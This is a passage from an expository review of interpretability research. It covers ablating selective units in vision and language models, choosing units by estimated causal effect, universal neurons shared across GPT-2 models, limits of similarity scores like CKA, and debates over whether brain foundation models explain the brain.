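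Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts its effect on behaviour. They measured selectivity as

(m − m̄) / (m + m̄)

where m is the unit's average output for its preferred class and m̄ its average output for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then fixed the output of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error rose. (In convolutional networks they silenced a whole channel.)

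In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by silencing it was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, silencing selective channels did no more damage than silencing unselective ones. Measuring how much information a unit carried about all the classes gave similar results, so the findings did not depend on this particular definition of selectivity.

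Overall error can hide damage to a few classes, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing some units greatly reduced accuracy on particular classes. It also repeated the ablations along randomly rotated axes and found that the original units were more specialised than these random directions. For accuracy across all classes, the original units had only a small advantage.

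*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that silencing class-selective units lowered accuracy for particular classes, but not always for the class the unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. These results support the idea that single units have specific roles, but not the idea that their tuning reveals those roles. If silencing a "dog unit" mainly harms the recognition of cars, for example, the label is a poor guide to what the unit does.

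Silencing one unit at a time can also miss a unit's contribution. Suppose a later unit responds whenever unit A or unit B is active, and A and B always respond together. Silencing only one of them makes no difference, but silencing both removes the response. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points to such redundancy to explain why one team found little effect of selectivity when they silenced single units but a mild benefit when they silenced many together.

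Silencing a unit is also limited as a test because it disrupts a network that learned to work with that unit present. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, silencing can show whether a trained network uses selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that networks can do without class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse.

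### Silencing units in language models

Recent experiments on language models often borrow the localizer method from brain imaging, and the results depend heavily on which units researchers choose and how many they silence. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected units that respond to grammar and tested the models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Silencing the top 0.5 per cent of units lowered performance by 5.34 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for the same number of random units. When the researchers silenced 5 per cent of units, performance fell by 15.17 per cent for the selected units and 12.72 per cent for random ones. Removing any 5 per cent of units harms a model, so researchers can tell whether the selected units are special only by silencing small sets.

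*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) found that silencing the key units for verbs in the language model Llama-3 changed the part of speech in 46.3 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for random units. For adverbs, the figures were 37 and 0.85 per cent.

However, random controls may not be enough. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a language localizer to find a "language network" in several models, and silencing that network impaired the models' performance. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that the localizer may have picked out a few units with extreme outputs. Setting such a unit to zero changes the later layers' input far more than silencing an ordinary unit does, even if the unit is unrelated to language. Extreme values are common in the residual stream, so this is a serious alternative explanation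 for the impairment.

The localizer did worse with reasoning. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for reasoning about other minds, they compared stories in which someone has a false belief with stories about an inaccurate photograph. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the most active 1 per cent of units to zero.

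Silencing the selected units did not lower accuracy significantly more than silencing random units or the least active ones. On one set of mathematics problems, silencing the least active units lowered it significantly more. Silencing the mathematics units also lowered performance on stories about other minds more than silencing the units selected for those stories did. The localizers were narrow, with only ten stories of each kind and no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, so better stimuli might find better units. But someone who labelled these units by their responses would have been wrong about what they do.

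Researchers can instead choose units by their estimated effect. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in six models. They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated each unit's importance as

(a′ − a) × g

where a and a′ are the unit's outputs for the two problems, and g is how much the model's preference between the two answers changes when the unit's output rises by 1. A unit that goes from 2 to 12 with a g of 0.001 scores 0.01. A unit that goes only from 2 to 5 but has a g of 0.1 scores 0.3. The first unit distinguishes the problems much more clearly, but the second has 30 times the estimated effect on the answer.

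They took the top 0.1 per cent of units for one task, replaced their outputs with those for the altered problem, and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks:

| Units important for a task in | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
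| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These four kinds of task rely on different networks in the human brain, and they relied on largely different units in the models. This is good evidence that small sets of units can have specific causal roles in language models. The models resemble the brain in how the tasks group together, but this does not match any unit to a neuron. The result also does not show that labels based on tuning are correct, because the researchers never selected units by how strongly they respond. The contrast with the failed localizers does not cleanly test the two selection methods, because Jamaa and colleagues silenced the outputs of whole layers' blocks, while Han, Andreas and colleagues studied units inside the layers.

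*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared ways of choosing units, using Chinese and English text in 17 models. When it ranked units by estimated effect, silencing the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in every model. Ranking units by how strongly they fire gave different results, because some units are very active for a language but have little effect on the model's predictions. The only conclusion that held under both rankings was that most models have some units specific to a language. Which language, and how cleanly the units separated, depended on the ranking.

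### Features that recur in independent systems

The best case for using brain matches comes from the *universality hypothesis*, the speculation by Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form in many different networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) draw on this hypothesis to argue that researchers seeking important features should look for ones that recur, since these are less likely to be accidents of one training run.

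How strongly a feature's recurrence in a second system suggests that it is meaningful depends on how often accidental features recur too. If half of all meaningful features appear in a second system but only 5 per cent of accidental ones do, finding a feature in both multiplies the odds that it is meaningful by ten. Two networks of the same design trained on the same data may share many accidental features. If 40 per cent of accidental features recur, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.25. A brain and a network differ in their materials, their history and probably how they learn, so a match between them should be stronger evidence than a match between two networks. This advantage disappears when a correlation in the stimuli produces the match, as it did with letters and sounds.

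Comparisons of networks that differ only in their random starting weights provide some evidence that units which match across networks tend to be interpretable. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens. They called a unit universal if its best correlation with a unit in another model exceeded its best correlation with random mixtures of that model's units by more than 0.5, averaged over the other models. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3 per cent) qualified, and in the small one about 4 per cent did. Most had a clear interpretation. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a year. Universal units are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, as one would expect of units that detect a single feature.

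Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested whether such units matter. Silencing all the universal units changed a model's predictions much more than silencing all the others did, even though the universal units made up only roughly 5 per cent of the total. However, they studied only small models, and much of the effect came from the first layer.

The rotation tests show that a network's axes are privileged, so single units are a reasonable place to start looking. De Varda and colleagues point out that if the axes were arbitrary, studying a unit would reveal no more than studying a random direction.

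A privileged axis can still be polysemantic. Suppose two systems each have a unit that responds equally to cats and to cars. The units match perfectly, and rotating either system's axes makes the match worse, yet neither unit has a single meaning.

Some axes are also better than the native ones, as the learned rotations showed, and some structures need more than one axis. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week around a circle. A unit that measures position along the diameter through Sunday gives the same output for Monday and Saturday, so telling them apart takes a second unit. Studying the units one at a time could miss the circle.

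The central practical claim, that units matching the brain are easier to interpret, still lacks direct support. If it is true, people should find matched units easier to describe than unmatched ones from the same layer, but the matching experiments in macaque V4, IT and face patches did not make this comparison. The nearest evidence comes from Higgins and colleagues, who found that more disentangled versions of their network aligned better with face neurons. However, they compared whole networks rather than individual units, and disentanglement is a mathematical score, not a measure of what people understand. Gurnee and colleagues' universal units are easy to interpret, but they match units in other networks, not neurons in the brain.

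### How similar systems can compute different things

A high similarity score between a whole network and a brain area does not necessarily make the labels of individual neurons more trustworthy. The usual scores give more weight to features with more variance, so the imbalance between easy and hard features affects them too.

A simplified version of Lampinen and colleagues' network shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a network represents only an easy feature and an independent hard one, with ten times as much variance for the easy feature. The formula for CKA then gives:

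| Compared with a network that represents | CKA |
|---|---|
| Only the easy feature | 0.995 |
| Only the hard feature | 0.10 |
| The easy feature in the same proportion, and a different hard feature | 0.99 |

The two networks in the last row compute different things from the same input, but their score is almost perfect. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern with RSA in trained networks. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

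The variance is unequal partly because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several incompatible ways. To compute exclusive-or, one network might use a unit for "A but not B" and another for "B but not A", then add their outputs. A second network might use units for "A or B" and "A and B", then subtract the second from the first. The second network's units respond identically to A alone and B alone, so no function of their outputs can recover which one was present. The first network's units respond differently to those two inputs, but identically to "both" and "neither". Neither network's units can therefore fully predict the other's, even though both networks solve the same task.

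Two animals could compute some features differently. Researchers who use the agreement between animals as the ceiling for a model would then leave out those features, and a model could reach the ceiling without representing them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a bias towards simple features may also help explain why very different network designs predict the brain about equally well. They found the bias in several kinds of network, but it is not known whether brains share it.

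In principle, activity can reveal even less about a computation. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, a system disguises two digits by adding a secret random digit to each, then adds the disguised digits together, keeping only the last digit of every sum. Subtracting the two secret digits at the end gives the last digit of the true answer. If the secret digits change every time, the disguised digits are unrelated to the original ones, so their tuning is flat even though the system needs them to get the right answer. Nobody suggests that the brain works like this, but the example shows that one cannot determine what a system computes from tuning alone or from a similarity score alone.

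### Whether models that predict the brain explain it

Neuroscientists face a version of the same problem when they try to use networks to understand the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, which are large networks trained on vast amounts of neural data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among the organizations that have released or started building one. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too.

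The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* makes the sceptical case by comparing Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the spike with AlphaFold. The equations predicted the spike's shape and also explained it, as sodium flowing quickly into the cell and potassium flowing slowly out. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but gives people no comparable account to reason with. The essay predicts that neuroscience will also end up with accurate models that offer no such account.

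The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* is more hopeful. It argues that these models succeed because patterns of population activity recur across individuals and related tasks, and that researchers are already learning new things from the models. If so, good predictions reveal something real about the brain. But these recurring patterns are a form of shared information and need not identify any particular neuron's role.

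In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) ask whether foundation models will transform brain science. According to the Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), they expect a transformation, but scientists first need to understand the models' internal mechanisms better. Toneva likewise proposes treating a network as a model organism, like a mouse or a fruit fly, that researchers must study and perturb before they can learn from it. Toneva's group also trains language models further on brain recordings from natural tasks, such as listening to a story. These models predict brain activity better for new people and new stories, and their predictions rely on more than word length.

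These proposals use interpretability to explain the models, then use the models to explain the brain. The argument from matched neurons instead uses the brain to explain the models. The two approaches can support each other only where either the brain or the model is already well understood. Because researchers already knew a good deal about the auditory cortex, Toneva's team was able to discover that word length explained the match. In a less familiar brain area, the same match could have led researchers to give a neuron and a unit the same wrong label.
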